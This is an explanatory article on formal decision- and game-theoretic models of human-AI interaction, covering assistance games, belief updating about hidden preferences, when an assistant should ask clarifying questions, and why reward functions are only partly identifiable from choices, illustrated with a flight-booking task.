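# Formal models of human-AI interaction with hidden preferences and observable outputs

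## States, observations and hidden preferences

Formal models of human-AI interaction describe mathematically how a person and an AI system affect each other over a series of turns. The AI cannot directly observe what the person wants, the person cannot inspect the AI's internal workings, and each sees only part of what happens. Most of the models come from decision theory and game theory. Researchers use them to prove what an assistant can learn about its user's preferences, when it should ask, and when the user can rely on what it shows her. The same mathematics applies to robots, chatbots and recommendation software because it requires only a list of what each party can do, what each party sees, and what happens next.

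### A flight booking, taken apart

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which an assistant recommends flights to a simulated traveller over five rounds. In each round, both see three flights, the assistant recommends one, and the traveller replies with the one she prefers. One sample round offers a $100 flight with two stops that takes 10 hours 15 minutes, a $370 flight with one stop that takes 7 hours 13 minutes, and a $750 non-stop flight that takes 4 hours 24 minutes. The assistant recommends the $100 flight, but the traveller says, without giving a reason, that she prefers the non-stop one. In another round, the assistant correctly recommends a $370 flight that takes 5 hours 5 minutes over one that takes 15 minutes longer and costs $80 less.

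Her reasons sit in the hidden preference, written θ (theta). For the same task, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, write θ as four weights, one each for departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and a negative weight on price means that she likes cheap flights. The utility of a flight o, meaning how good it is for her, is the sum of its features times her weights:

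U(o, θ) = o₁θ₁ + o₂θ₂ + o₃θ₃ + o₄θ₄

Each of the four weights can take five values, which gives 625 combinations. Qiu and colleagues count 624 possible travellers, presumably because a traveller whose weights are all zero would have no reason to choose anything.

A reply can be a description as well as a choice. The flight task comes from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), which paired people online and had one person in each pair describe the flight she wanted in her own words. "The JetBlue flight" identifies a flight and also hints that the airline matters more to her than the fare. The assistant's actions included asking for another description when it was unsure.

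### The general model

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, give a definition wide enough to hold most of the models in this field. It is a tuple, which is just an ordered list of parts:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴬ}, T, {Θ, R}, {Ωᴴ, Ωᴬ}, O, P₀, γ⟩

The superscript H marks the human and A the AI.

| Part | Meaning | In the flight booking |
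|---|---|---|
| S | possible states s | the three flights on offer and the round number |
| Aᴴ, Aᴬ | actions open to each party | naming a flight; recommending a flight |
| T(s′ \| s, aᴴ, aᴬ) | transition function: the probability of each next state s′ | three new flights, whatever anyone did before |
| Θ | possible hidden preferences θ | the 624 weight vectors |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ) | reward in one round | the utility to her of the recommended flight |
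| Ωᴴ, Ωᴬ | what each party might observe | the flights and the other party's last action |
| O(oᴴ, oᴬ \| s′, aᴴ, aᴬ) | probability of each pair of observations | certain, since both see the flights and each other's actions |
| P₀(s, θ) | probabilities at the start | every traveller equally likely |
| γ | discount factor, from 0 to 1 | 1, if all five rounds count the same |

The reward in the table is one of several possible choices. Qiu and colleagues score the assistant by whether it recommends her favourite flight, so a flight she likes almost as much gets the same score as a dreadful one.

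One round of the general model runs as follows.

1. The situation is in some state s. Neither party need know all of it.
2. Each party chooses an action by its policy, a rule that turns everything it has seen and done so far into its next action. The person's policy πᴴ also uses θ. The AI's policy πᴬ cannot.
3. The two actions and the state produce a reward, whose size depends on θ. The AI may never see the number.
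4. The transition function T yields the next state s′.
5. The observation function O yields oᴴ for the person and oᴬ for the AI. Each party adds its own observation to its history, and the next round begins.

A modeller can make the parties take turns in step 2, rather than act simultaneously, by including whose turn it is in the state and ignoring the other party's action. In the flight task, the assistant moves first. In other models, the person moves first so that the AI can observe her move before choosing its own.

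Over the whole exchange, both parties aim at the same quantity, the expected discounted sum of rewards:

E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

With γ = 0.9, a reward four rounds away is weighted by 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, relative to the same reward now. A policy is a best response if no other policy achieves a higher expected sum of discounted rewards against the other party's fixed policy. Treating the AI as sharing the person's reward is a strong assumption about how it was built.

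The flight booking does not use two features of this model, because actions do not influence which flights come next and neither party sees more of the state than the other. To use the second feature, suppose the airline cancels the $370 flight one day in five, and only the assistant has access to the airline's record. The record is then part of the state, and it appears in oᴬ but not in oᴴ. The traveller can now make inferences too, since she may learn something about the airline from a recommendation against the $370 flight.

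### Markov decision processes

A model of human-AI interaction with only one party and no hidden information reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of planning in AI. It has states, actions, a transition function, a reward and a discount factor, and the single decision maker always sees the state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

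Say a trip is worth $500 to a traveller and the fare today is $370. If she waits until tomorrow, the fare falls to $290 with probability 0.6 and rises to $450 with probability 0.4, and she then buys. Buying now yields 500 − 370 = 130. Waiting yields 210 or 50, which is 0.6 × 210 + 0.4 × 50 = 146 on average, times γ because it comes a day later. With γ = 0.9 waiting is worth 131.4 and she waits, barely. With γ = 0.8 it is worth 116.8 and she buys. The general form of this calculation is the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a state by the values of the states that may follow it:

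V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all next states s′. A computer can start from arbitrary values and apply the equation repeatedly until the values converge.

### Beliefs and Bayes' rule

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the decision maker sees only an observation o whose probability depends on the state. It has to act on its belief b, a probability for every state it might be in. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out how the belief changes after an action a and a new observation o:

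b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum over the old states s gives the predicted probability of each new state before the observation is taken into account. The factor in front then gives more weight to the new states that make the observation likely. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results are divided by their total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

An assistant's problem takes this form once θ counts as a part of the state that the AI never sees. Since θ stays put during the exchange (some models let preferences drift), there is no movement to predict, and what is left is Bayes' rule in its plainest form:

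new belief in θ ∝ probability of her choice if θ were true × old belief in θ

The two sample rounds are enough to try it out. We ignore stops and departure times, and rescale travel time so that 4 hours 24 minutes is 0 and 10 hours 15 minutes is 1, and price so that $100 is 0 and $750 is 1. We start with three possible travellers, all equally likely, and assume that each names her favourite flight with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. The real traveller chose the $750 flight and then, in the other round, the $370 flight over alternatives at $290 and $150.

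| Possible traveller | Weights on duration, price | Favourites | Belief at first | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about time only | −1, 0 | $750, $370 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Time first, then price | −1, −0.5 | $750, $290 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Cares about price only | 0, −1 | $100, $150 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The first choice nearly rules out the bargain hunter and leaves the other two types equally likely, and the second choice distinguishes between them. Between the rounds, the AI must make a recommendation while still uncertain, which it can do by averaging each flight's utility over its belief. The average is −0.232 for the $370 flight and −0.236 for the $290 flight, so the AI recommends the $370 flight.

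The 0.8 in this example is an assumption about the person's policy, and the result depends on it. If she had picked at random, each choice would have had probability one third under every θ, and the belief would not have changed. The simulated traveller in Qiu and colleagues' work never makes mistakes, so for her the probabilities are 1 and 0, and after two rounds only the first row would remain possible. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats it as a distinctive feature of models of assistance that what the AI learns from an action depends on what the person would have done under other preferences.

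Beliefs also keep the problem to a manageable size. Even with the flights fixed in advance, three possible recommendations and three possible replies per round make 9⁵ = 59,049 histories over five rounds. A belief over 624 travellers is 624 numbers, however long the exchange lasts. Hadfield-Menell recounts the classic result that an agent in a POMDP can act optimally using only its current belief, without the full history. This result applies to a single decision maker. When both parties have private observations, each may also need to consider what the other has seen.

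### What to count as the state

A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, but modellers differ in what they include in it. In the flight model, the state contains only flights. If the assistant's earlier suggestions changed which flights the website offered, the modeller would have to add the conversation so far.

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) defines the state broadly, with three components: the state of the world, the AI's internal state (for a chatbot, say, a numerical encoding of the conversation), and the person's internal state, meaning their current beliefs and intentions. In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl. The danger depends on whether the bowl is metal, whether anything in the conversation has revealed that, and whether the child knows that metal is dangerous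 in a microwave. No party observes the full state, and the AI has direct access only to its own component.

*More Than Irrational* (2025) also models the person's cognitive state, which each observation updates by a rule with its own hidden parameter. The AI keeps a joint belief about that state and that parameter. In this model, a strange choice can result from the person's mistaken belief, whereas the flight model could only explain it by an odd preference.

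A user-machine-environment model makes the person's knowledge the centre of the state. Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, describe a stochastic game, which is a Markov decision process with more than one player. The user's state s is what she currently knows about a question. She writes a prompt r, the machine in state m returns a reply o(m, r), and the environment around her has a state e. The three states move by separate rules:

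- her knowledge by Pₛ(s′ | s, o, e)
- the environment by Pₑ(e′ | s, e)
- the machine by Pₘ(m′ | m, r)

The machine learns about the environment only through what the user types. The state in the general tuple consists of s, m and e.

In Hu-Bolz and Stovold's simplest simulation, every state is 0 or 1, with s = 1 for good knowledge. The chance of good knowledge in the next round is the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), where x is a weighted sum. The weights are 2 for present knowledge, 2 for the better kind of prompt, −1 for a stronger machine and 1 for a more complex environment. If the environment is simple, the machine is stronger, the reply is 1 and the remaining terms are zero, a user without good knowledge gains it with probability σ(2 − 1) = 0.73 after the better prompt and σ(−1) = 0.27 after the worse one. A user who already has good knowledge keeps it with probability σ(3)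 = 0.95 after the better prompt and σ(1) = 0.73 after the worse one. Hu-Bolz and Stovold chose these weights for the simulation, so the figures illustrate how the model works and are not evidence about real users.

The user's payoff is a weighted satisfaction term, αu(s, r), minus the cost of reading the reply. This cost has a minus sign in the definition but a plus sign in the long-run sum built from it, an inconsistency that anyone reusing the model would have to resolve. There is no hidden θ, so the model cannot represent what the machine learns about the user's preferences. It can represent whether the exchange leaves the user knowing more, which the flight model cannot do because its state does not include the user's knowledge.

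### Where the models came from

Inverse reinforcement learning is the oldest precursor of these models. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour that is optimal for it in a Markov decision process. This is the reverse of planning, which derives behaviour from a reward function. The learner observes the behaviour but takes no actions itself.

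*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) models an observer that can also help. In its hidden-goal Markov decision process, a person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find on a computer. She and the assistant then take turns, one action each, though the assistant may pass. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything she does, so only the goal is hidden. This is like a set of ordinary decision processes, one per goal, with the assistant acting in one of them without knowing which. The tuple that defines the model includes the person's policy, which is fixed and need not be a good one, so she is in effect part of the assistant's environment.

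*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the human as a player. It does so because people behave differently in front of a learner. For example, someone making coffee efficiently is a poor teacher of coffee making, and would do better to show the robot where the spare beans are. Dylan Hadfield-Menell later explained on the podcast AXRP that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person does not know the robot is watching. In the 2016 model, which later work calls an assistance game, both parties receive the human's reward, but only the human knows θ. Both still see the full state and each other's actions. The general tuple drops that assumption by giving each party separate observations, and Emmons and colleagues examined the consequences.

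### Three questions

A model of this form leaves each party with something to find out, and the person with something to achieve.

Each round, the AI observes oᴬ and updates its belief about the person's hidden preferences, θ. Whether that belief converges on the true value of θ depends on how the person makes choices and how accurately the AI models that process.

The person knows θ, but she may not know the state, and she does not see πᴬ, the rule the AI acts by. She has to infer both from her observations, oᴴ, part of which the AI may control.

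The user's actions affect the world partly through the AI's policy. She may be able to bring about some outcomes with the right sequence of requests, while no sequence of requests will produce others.

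## How an AI infers preferences from a person's choices

In the simplest case, the AI only watches as a person picks from a set of options, then works backwards from her choice to the preferences that would explain it. In the three-traveller example, she was as likely to pick a flight she loathes as one she likes almost as much as her favourite. In most models in the field, by contrast, she makes bad mistakes less often than small ones.

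### The Boltzmann choice rule

A Boltzmann-rational person chooses option o with probability

P(o | θ) = exp(β U(o, θ)) / Σ exp(β U(o′, θ))

The sum runs over all the available options o′. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better ones. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best. Her choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so if one option is better than another by one unit, she is exp(β) times as likely to choose it.

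Once the AI has seen choices c₁ to cₙ, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(c₁ | θ) × … × P(cₙ | θ)

The product assumes that θ stays fixed and that each choice depends only on θ and the options, so the order of the choices doesn't matter. It also assumes that the person chooses to satisfy her own preferences, not to inform the AI, an assumption that assistance games drop.

Suppose an assistant serves two equally common kinds of user. One cares only about price and the other only about speed. Each user repeatedly chooses between a cheap, slow flight and an expensive, fast one. The flight that suits her is worth 1 to her, and the other is worth 0. With β = 1, a price-minded user takes the cheap flight with probability e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73, and a speed-minded user takes it with probability 1/(e + 1) ≈ 0.27. The first probability is e (about 2.72) times the second, so each choice of the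 cheap flight multiplies the odds that the user is price-minded by e. Each choice of the fast flight divides those odds by e, so choosing the cheap flight twice and the fast one once gives the same odds as choosing the cheap flight once.

The AI has to assume some value of β, and a larger one makes it learn faster:

| Cheap choices seen | Belief that she is price-minded, β = 1 | Same, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
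| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.9999 |

Learning this quickly is justified only if people are that consistent. If the AI assumes β = 3 but its users behave as if β = 1, then after one cheap choice it puts the chance that the user is speed-minded at about 5%, when 27% of users who start with a cheap choice are speed-minded. An infinite β is worse, because one cheap choice makes the AI certain that the user is not speed-minded. If the user then makes a fast choice, the two choices together have zero probability under either hypothesis, and Bayes' rule can't give a posterior.

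The difference in value between the options matters in the same way as β. If the suitable flight were worth only 0.1 more to her than the other, each choice would multiply the odds by exp(0.1), or 1.11, and the AI would need ten choices to learn as much as it does from one here. If two values of θ always predict the same choices, the AI cannot tell them apart, however many choices it observes.

A person's wording can enter the same calculation. Lin and colleagues model a speaker who chooses her words partly to get the right flight now and partly to describe what she likes in general:

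P(words | θ) = α P(words that get the flight | θ) + (1 − α) P(words that describe her taste | θ)

The weight α measures how short-sighted she is. The first term contains the Boltzmann rule because she must choose a flight before she can ask for it. Lin and colleagues set β to infinity in that term because the people in their data mostly asked for the best flight available. Their model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that use her words only to identify a flight.

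### Language models on the flight task

Qiu and colleagues used the five-round flight task to check whether language models do anything like this. After each round, they tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights without giving it feedback.

The benchmark was a Bayesian Assistant, a program that maintains an exact probability distribution over all 624 possible travellers and recommends the flight that scores highest under its average estimate of the weights. Its choice rule is equivalent to an infinite β.

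| Assistant | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, off the shelf | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, off the shelf | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B, off the shelf | 45% | 58% |
| People in the assistant's role | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on true answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant's answers | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

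Guessing would get 33%. Even the Bayesian Assistant stays well short of 100%, because five choices usually leave several travellers in the running.

Most of the off-the-shelf models, which date from 2024 and 2025, barely improved after the first round. Gemma, a small open-weights model from Google, did little better when prompted to reason step by step or given 30 rounds. Part of the problem was that it did not use what it had learned about the traveller. When Gemma was asked to rate how much the traveller cared about each feature, recommendations calculated from its ratings were right 48% of the time, compared with 37% for its own recommendations. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple heuristics, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

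Training helped Gemma a lot. Surprisingly, a version trained on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, many of which were wrong in the early rounds, ended 15 points ahead of a version trained on the traveller's true choices. This may be because the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations always follow from the conversation so far. The traveller's true choice in round 1 does not follow from anything the model has seen, so a model trained on it is partly learning to guess. The errors themselves were not the reason, since a third version, trained on true choices with 40% of them replaced by random mistakes, reached only 45%.

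The skill carried over to similar tasks. After training with the Bayesian Assistant only on flights, Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on hotel recommendations. On a shopping task with real product descriptions, it rose from 54% to 73%, compared with 84% for a version trained directly on shopping.

Qiu and colleagues had 500 participants rate their own preferences and then choose flights. Every trained assistant did worse with them than with simulated travellers, because people's choices did not always fit the preferences they had stated. The Bayesian Assistant's performance dropped more than that of the language models it was used to train, probably because its β is infinite, so a single choice that conflicts with a user's true preferences rules them out permanently. In simulations by Tsvilodub and colleagues, the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy in round five fell from 81% to 68% when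 one of the traveller's choices was random, and to 42% when three were. The untrained models did rather well with real people from the start, presumably because many people prefer cheap flights, but did not improve as they saw more choices.

### Beliefs inside the trained models

A model could learn to give a Bayesian's answers without representing anything like a belief about the traveller. In October 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the internals of the three versions of Gemma. They first scored each version by how often it agreed with the Bayesian Assistant, whether or not the traveller did. Agreement was 0.84 after Bayesian training, 0.69 after training on true answers, and near the chance level of 0.33 without training. The Bayes-trained model also stayed closer to the Assistant's ranking when the two disagreed. In those cases, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's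 second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the model trained on true answers.

They then fitted linear probes, simple formulas that read a quantity off a network's internal activations. In both trained models, the Bayesian Assistant's belief about the traveller became readable around layers 15 to 25 of 42. The mismatch between the decoded belief and the Assistant's, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.25 for the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 for the other trained model. The untrained model did no better than a probe that treats all weights as equally likely, which scores between 0.62 and 0.77 depending on the feature.

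But a network can carry information that it never uses. To test whether the model uses its belief about a person's tastes, the researchers altered that belief. They averaged the activations from the 500 conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant assigned the highest probability to one taste, such as a liking for long flights, and blended this average into other conversations. If the model uses this information, its recommendation should change exactly when the Bayesian Assistant's would. The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 on this test, with equal weight given to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should stay the same. The model trained on true answers scored 0.52, which is close to chance. Blending in random activations of the same size had almost no effect.

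The difference between the two models came partly from their beliefs and partly from how they used them. Giving the Bayes-trained model's beliefs to the model trained on true answers raised that model's score from 0.52 to 0.61, and the reverse swap lowered the Bayes-trained model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. The researchers also decoded each model's beliefs and calculated recommendations from them with an explicit formula. This raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant from 0.84 to 0.86 for the Bayes-trained model and from 0.69 to 0.78 for the model trained on true answers, which shows that the second model's beliefs contained information about the traveller that it did not fully use in its recommendations.

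These results are good evidence that a language model can learn to hold a belief about a user and act on it, at least in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on one highly structured task. It is less clear where in the model the belief is represented. Changing the activations at a single layer and word position had no effect, and the intervention worked only when it covered eight layers and 33 positions.

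### When to ask instead of guessing

Watching costs the person nothing, but it is slow, and the AI may have to act before it has seen enough. It can then guess or ask. Decision theory settles the matter by comparing what an answer is worth with what the question costs, an approach that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it as follows. The value of acting now on belief b is the expected utility of the best action a:

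V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

A question q may get various answers y, each of which would change the belief to some b_y. The value of information is the average improvement:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

The AI asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost c of asking, and otherwise acts.

In the price-or-speed example, the AI could also ask the user whether she cares more about price or speed. If it guesses, it recommends the cheap flight and is right with probability 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 or 0.95 after seeing zero, one, two or three cheap choices. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it is always right, so the question is worth 0.50, 0.27, 0.12 or 0.05. If asking carries a penalty of 0.1, the AI should ask after two or fewer cheap choices and guess after three.

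People also misspeak or misunderstand. *CAPTURE* (2026), which deals with assistants that must tell a real change of preference from a tampered memory, gives a rule for this case. If answers are wrong with probability ε and the AI will act on whatever answer it gets, it should ask only when its chance of guessing wrong exceeds c + ε. With ε = 0.1, the threshold in the example rises to 0.2, so the AI should stop asking after the second cheap choice instead of the third.

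#### Why uncertainty is the wrong thing to count

A common alternative is to ask the question that most reduces uncertainty about θ, and to stop when little uncertainty is left. The usual measure is expected information gain, the average drop in the entropy of the belief. This measure does not account for whether the answer could affect the AI's decision. Suppose all three flights leave at nine in the morning. Asking whether the traveller likes early departures might remove a full bit of uncertainty about her, but it could not change which flight to book today. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general point that an answer's information value cannot be positive if it changes neither the AI's belief nor the value of anything the AI might do next.

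*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that decides whether to ask the user a question or act. REVOIR has a language model propose several guesses at what the user wants, weighs them against the conversation, and simulates the user's answers to possible questions. It asks only if it estimates that asking is better than acting. The paper compares REVOIR with methods that try to reduce uncertainty, using ambiguous questions and a language model as the user. With GPT-5.4-mini as the assistant, those methods were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

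On a second benchmark, the assistant had to cook a meal for a simulated user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat a policy of always asking by about 6 points. The test conditions differed somewhat because REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues regard as a disadvantage.

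The rule also changes when the user can correct a mistake afterwards. Suppose a correction always fixes the mistake but lowers her utility by 0.2. After one cheap choice, the AI's guess is wrong 27% of the time, so guessing lowers her utility by 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.054 on average. Asking a question lowers it by 0.1, so the AI should guess. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users correct answers, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total. Ordinary reasoning models did not account for these trade-offs. Above a low level of reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications, apparently because it used the extra effort to refine an answer to its own interpretation of the question.

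#### Where the rule goes wrong

The calculation is only as good as the beliefs it uses. Dong and colleagues tested their version on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. In one test that mixed low and high stakes, a correct guess at an animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, their version scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65. With a penalty of 0.10, their version scored 1.38 and the best alternative 2.28. At 0.20, their version scored −0.96, whereas never asking would have scored 0.

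An assistant with accurate beliefs could not do that on average, since it would ask only questions it expected to be worth asking. The probable cause is the language model's estimates of its own uncertainty, which Dong and colleagues found less reliable for diagnoses than for animals.

A second weakness is that these systems look only one question ahead. Suppose a user has chosen the cheap flight twice, and the AI can only ask her to compare another cheap flight with another fast one, which she again answers with β = 1. Even if she picks the fast one, the AI's belief that she is price-minded falls only from 0.88 to 0.73, and it still recommends the cheap flight. The question therefore has a value of exactly zero, and the AI never asks it. Yet three such questions could change the recommendation. Together they are worth about 0.03, so they would be worth asking if the burden of each were less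 than 0.01. Choosing questions by information gain avoids this problem, because the first comparison provides about 0.07 bits.

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a Bayesian agent that picks its questions by information gain. In the film task, the agent asks a simulated user to compare pairs of films and then recommends one she has not seen. It models her choices with the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β = 10. Training moved the recommended film from the middle of the user's ranking (0.50, where 0 is the best) to near the top (0.10). The model gathered plenty of information by copying the agent's questions, but it made good recommendations only after it also learned to write down the agent's belief at each turn.

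The skill did not transfer to a kind of task left out of training. Qiu and colleagues' model's skill did transfer, but only from recommending flights to other recommendation tasks, whereas the three tasks here were choosing films, guessing words and decoding hidden circuits.

#### Several assistants and one person

Whether an AI agent should ask a person a question also depends on who else is waiting for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents that share one person's attention. Each agent lacks a piece of information, which it may find in old records or get by asking. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Suppose they contain it with probability 0.6, and each search would then find it half the time. The first search succeeds with probability 0.30. If it fails, the second succeeds with probability 0.21,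 and if that fails too, the third succeeds with probability 0.14. After enough failed searches, asking becomes better than searching again.

An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because it can keep working while the person answers. No priority score calculated for each agent separately can always put the questions in the best order, since every answer delays the others. Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three standard rules for when to ask.

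## Why choices alone leave preferences undetermined

A hidden quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. A person's reward function is not identifiable from her choices, because other reward functions would lead her to make exactly the same choices.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless because an assistant would give the same help whichever reward function was true. In other cases, two reward functions fit the person's choices equally well but call for opposite help.

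### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three causes of the problem for a person who always acts optimally:

- **Constant rewards.** If every outcome is worth the same to her, all behaviour is optimal, so indifference is consistent with anything she does.
- **Units.** Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four outcomes lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), which result from subtracting 1 and dividing by 3.
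- **Too few tests.** A traveller who cares only about price and one who cares only about speed behave identically if the cheapest flight is always the fastest.

The choice of units for utility makes no practical difference. Among the 624 simulated travellers, two who care only about price, one with a weight of −1 on it and the other −0.5, always pick the same flight, so the Bayesian Assistant can't distinguish them. Under the Boltzmann rule, only the product βU matters, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities the same. The AI can therefore measure how strong a person's preferences are only if it knows β.

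Too few tests can leave her preferences undetermined, but the AI can fix this by observing her in new situations. A single round in which the cheapest flight is slow distinguishes the two travellers. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose any transition function needs only a small number of well-chosen environments to determine the reward function up to its units. The exception is an indifferent person, who may happen to behave like someone with strong preferences.

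### Which ambiguities matter

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, classify ambiguities by the changes to a reward function that leave the data unchanged. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce in unlimited supply, and let g(R) be what the AI wants to compute from R, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every other reward function R′,

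f(R′) = f(R) implies g(R′) = g(R)

One such change is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is any function of the state that equals zero where the trip ends. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a traveller can fly direct or through a hub. The direct flight is worth 5, and the legs through the hub are worth 2 and 4. The hub route is worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, so she takes it. Now let Φ be 10 at the hub and 0 elsewhere. The first leg becomes worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 and the second 4 − 10 = −6, so the total is still 11 − 0.9 × 6 = 5.6. The new reward function describes someone who likes arriving at the hub and dislikes leaving it, but the traveller's choices are the same under both functions.

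Another change, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a flight is late half the time. If a traveller values arriving on time at 10 and arriving late at 0, the flight is worth 5 on average. It is also worth 5 to a traveller who values arriving on time at −10 and arriving late at 20, so both would rather take a train worth 6.

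How much remains undetermined depends on the data. Every kind of data in the table also leaves open the rewards for events that can never happen.

| Data, in unlimited supply | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Choice probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational person, β known | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
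| Error-free comparisons between parts of trips | The scale and, in some environments, everything but the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons between parts of trips, β known | Nothing further |

Comparisons that contain mistakes are more informative than error-free ones because the error rate shows how much better one option is. If a person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and chooses the better of two trips 73% of the time, that trip is better by 1 unit. If she chooses it 95% of the time, it is better by 3. Someone who never makes mistakes would choose the better trip every time in both cases. Mistakes lose this advantage if they don't follow the Boltzmann rule.

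Most of these ambiguities are harmless if the AI only has to find the best policy in the environment where it observed her. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they reveal only an ordering, and when outcomes are uncertain the AI also has to know how much better one is than another. The ambiguities matter more when the environment changes. If the airline improves and is late only 10% of the time, the flight becomes worth 9 to the ordinary traveller, who should now take it, and −7 to the odd one. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can give an action any expected reward in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state, as they do here.

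Combining two data sources helps if each provides information about preferences that the other lacks. Most sources from a single environment have similar gaps, so Skalse and colleagues suggest using data from several environments. For example, observing the travellers at both rates of lateness would distinguish them.

When no more data are available, the AI can still choose the decision with the smallest worst-case loss across all the reward functions that fit the data, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Suppose two reward functions fit, and flights A, B and C are worth 10, 7 and 0 under the first, and 0, 7 and 10 under the second. The AI recommends B, which loses 3 relative to the best flight in either case, because A or C could lose 10. The loss of 3 also measures how uninformative the data are for this decision.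 Most existing methods pick one of the fitting reward functions arbitrarily, which here would mean recommending A or C. The weakness of the worst-case method is that it ignores probabilities. It recommends B even if the AI is 90% sure of the first reward function, when A would be worth 9 on average and B only 7.

### When the model of the person is wrong

So far, we have assumed that the AI has a correct model of how the person chooses. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is unrealistic, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and decision science. A model that differs from how the person actually chooses is called misspecified. When several reward functions fit the person's choices, a careful AI remains uncertain which is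 right, but a misspecified model can make it confident in a false conclusion about the person's preferences.

It matters a great deal whether a small error in the model of behaviour causes a small or large error in the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large errors that shrank as the models improved. They also cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that the results can be catastrophic if the AI is wrong about which options the person had. Shah and colleagues tried learning the model from data instead of assuming one, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

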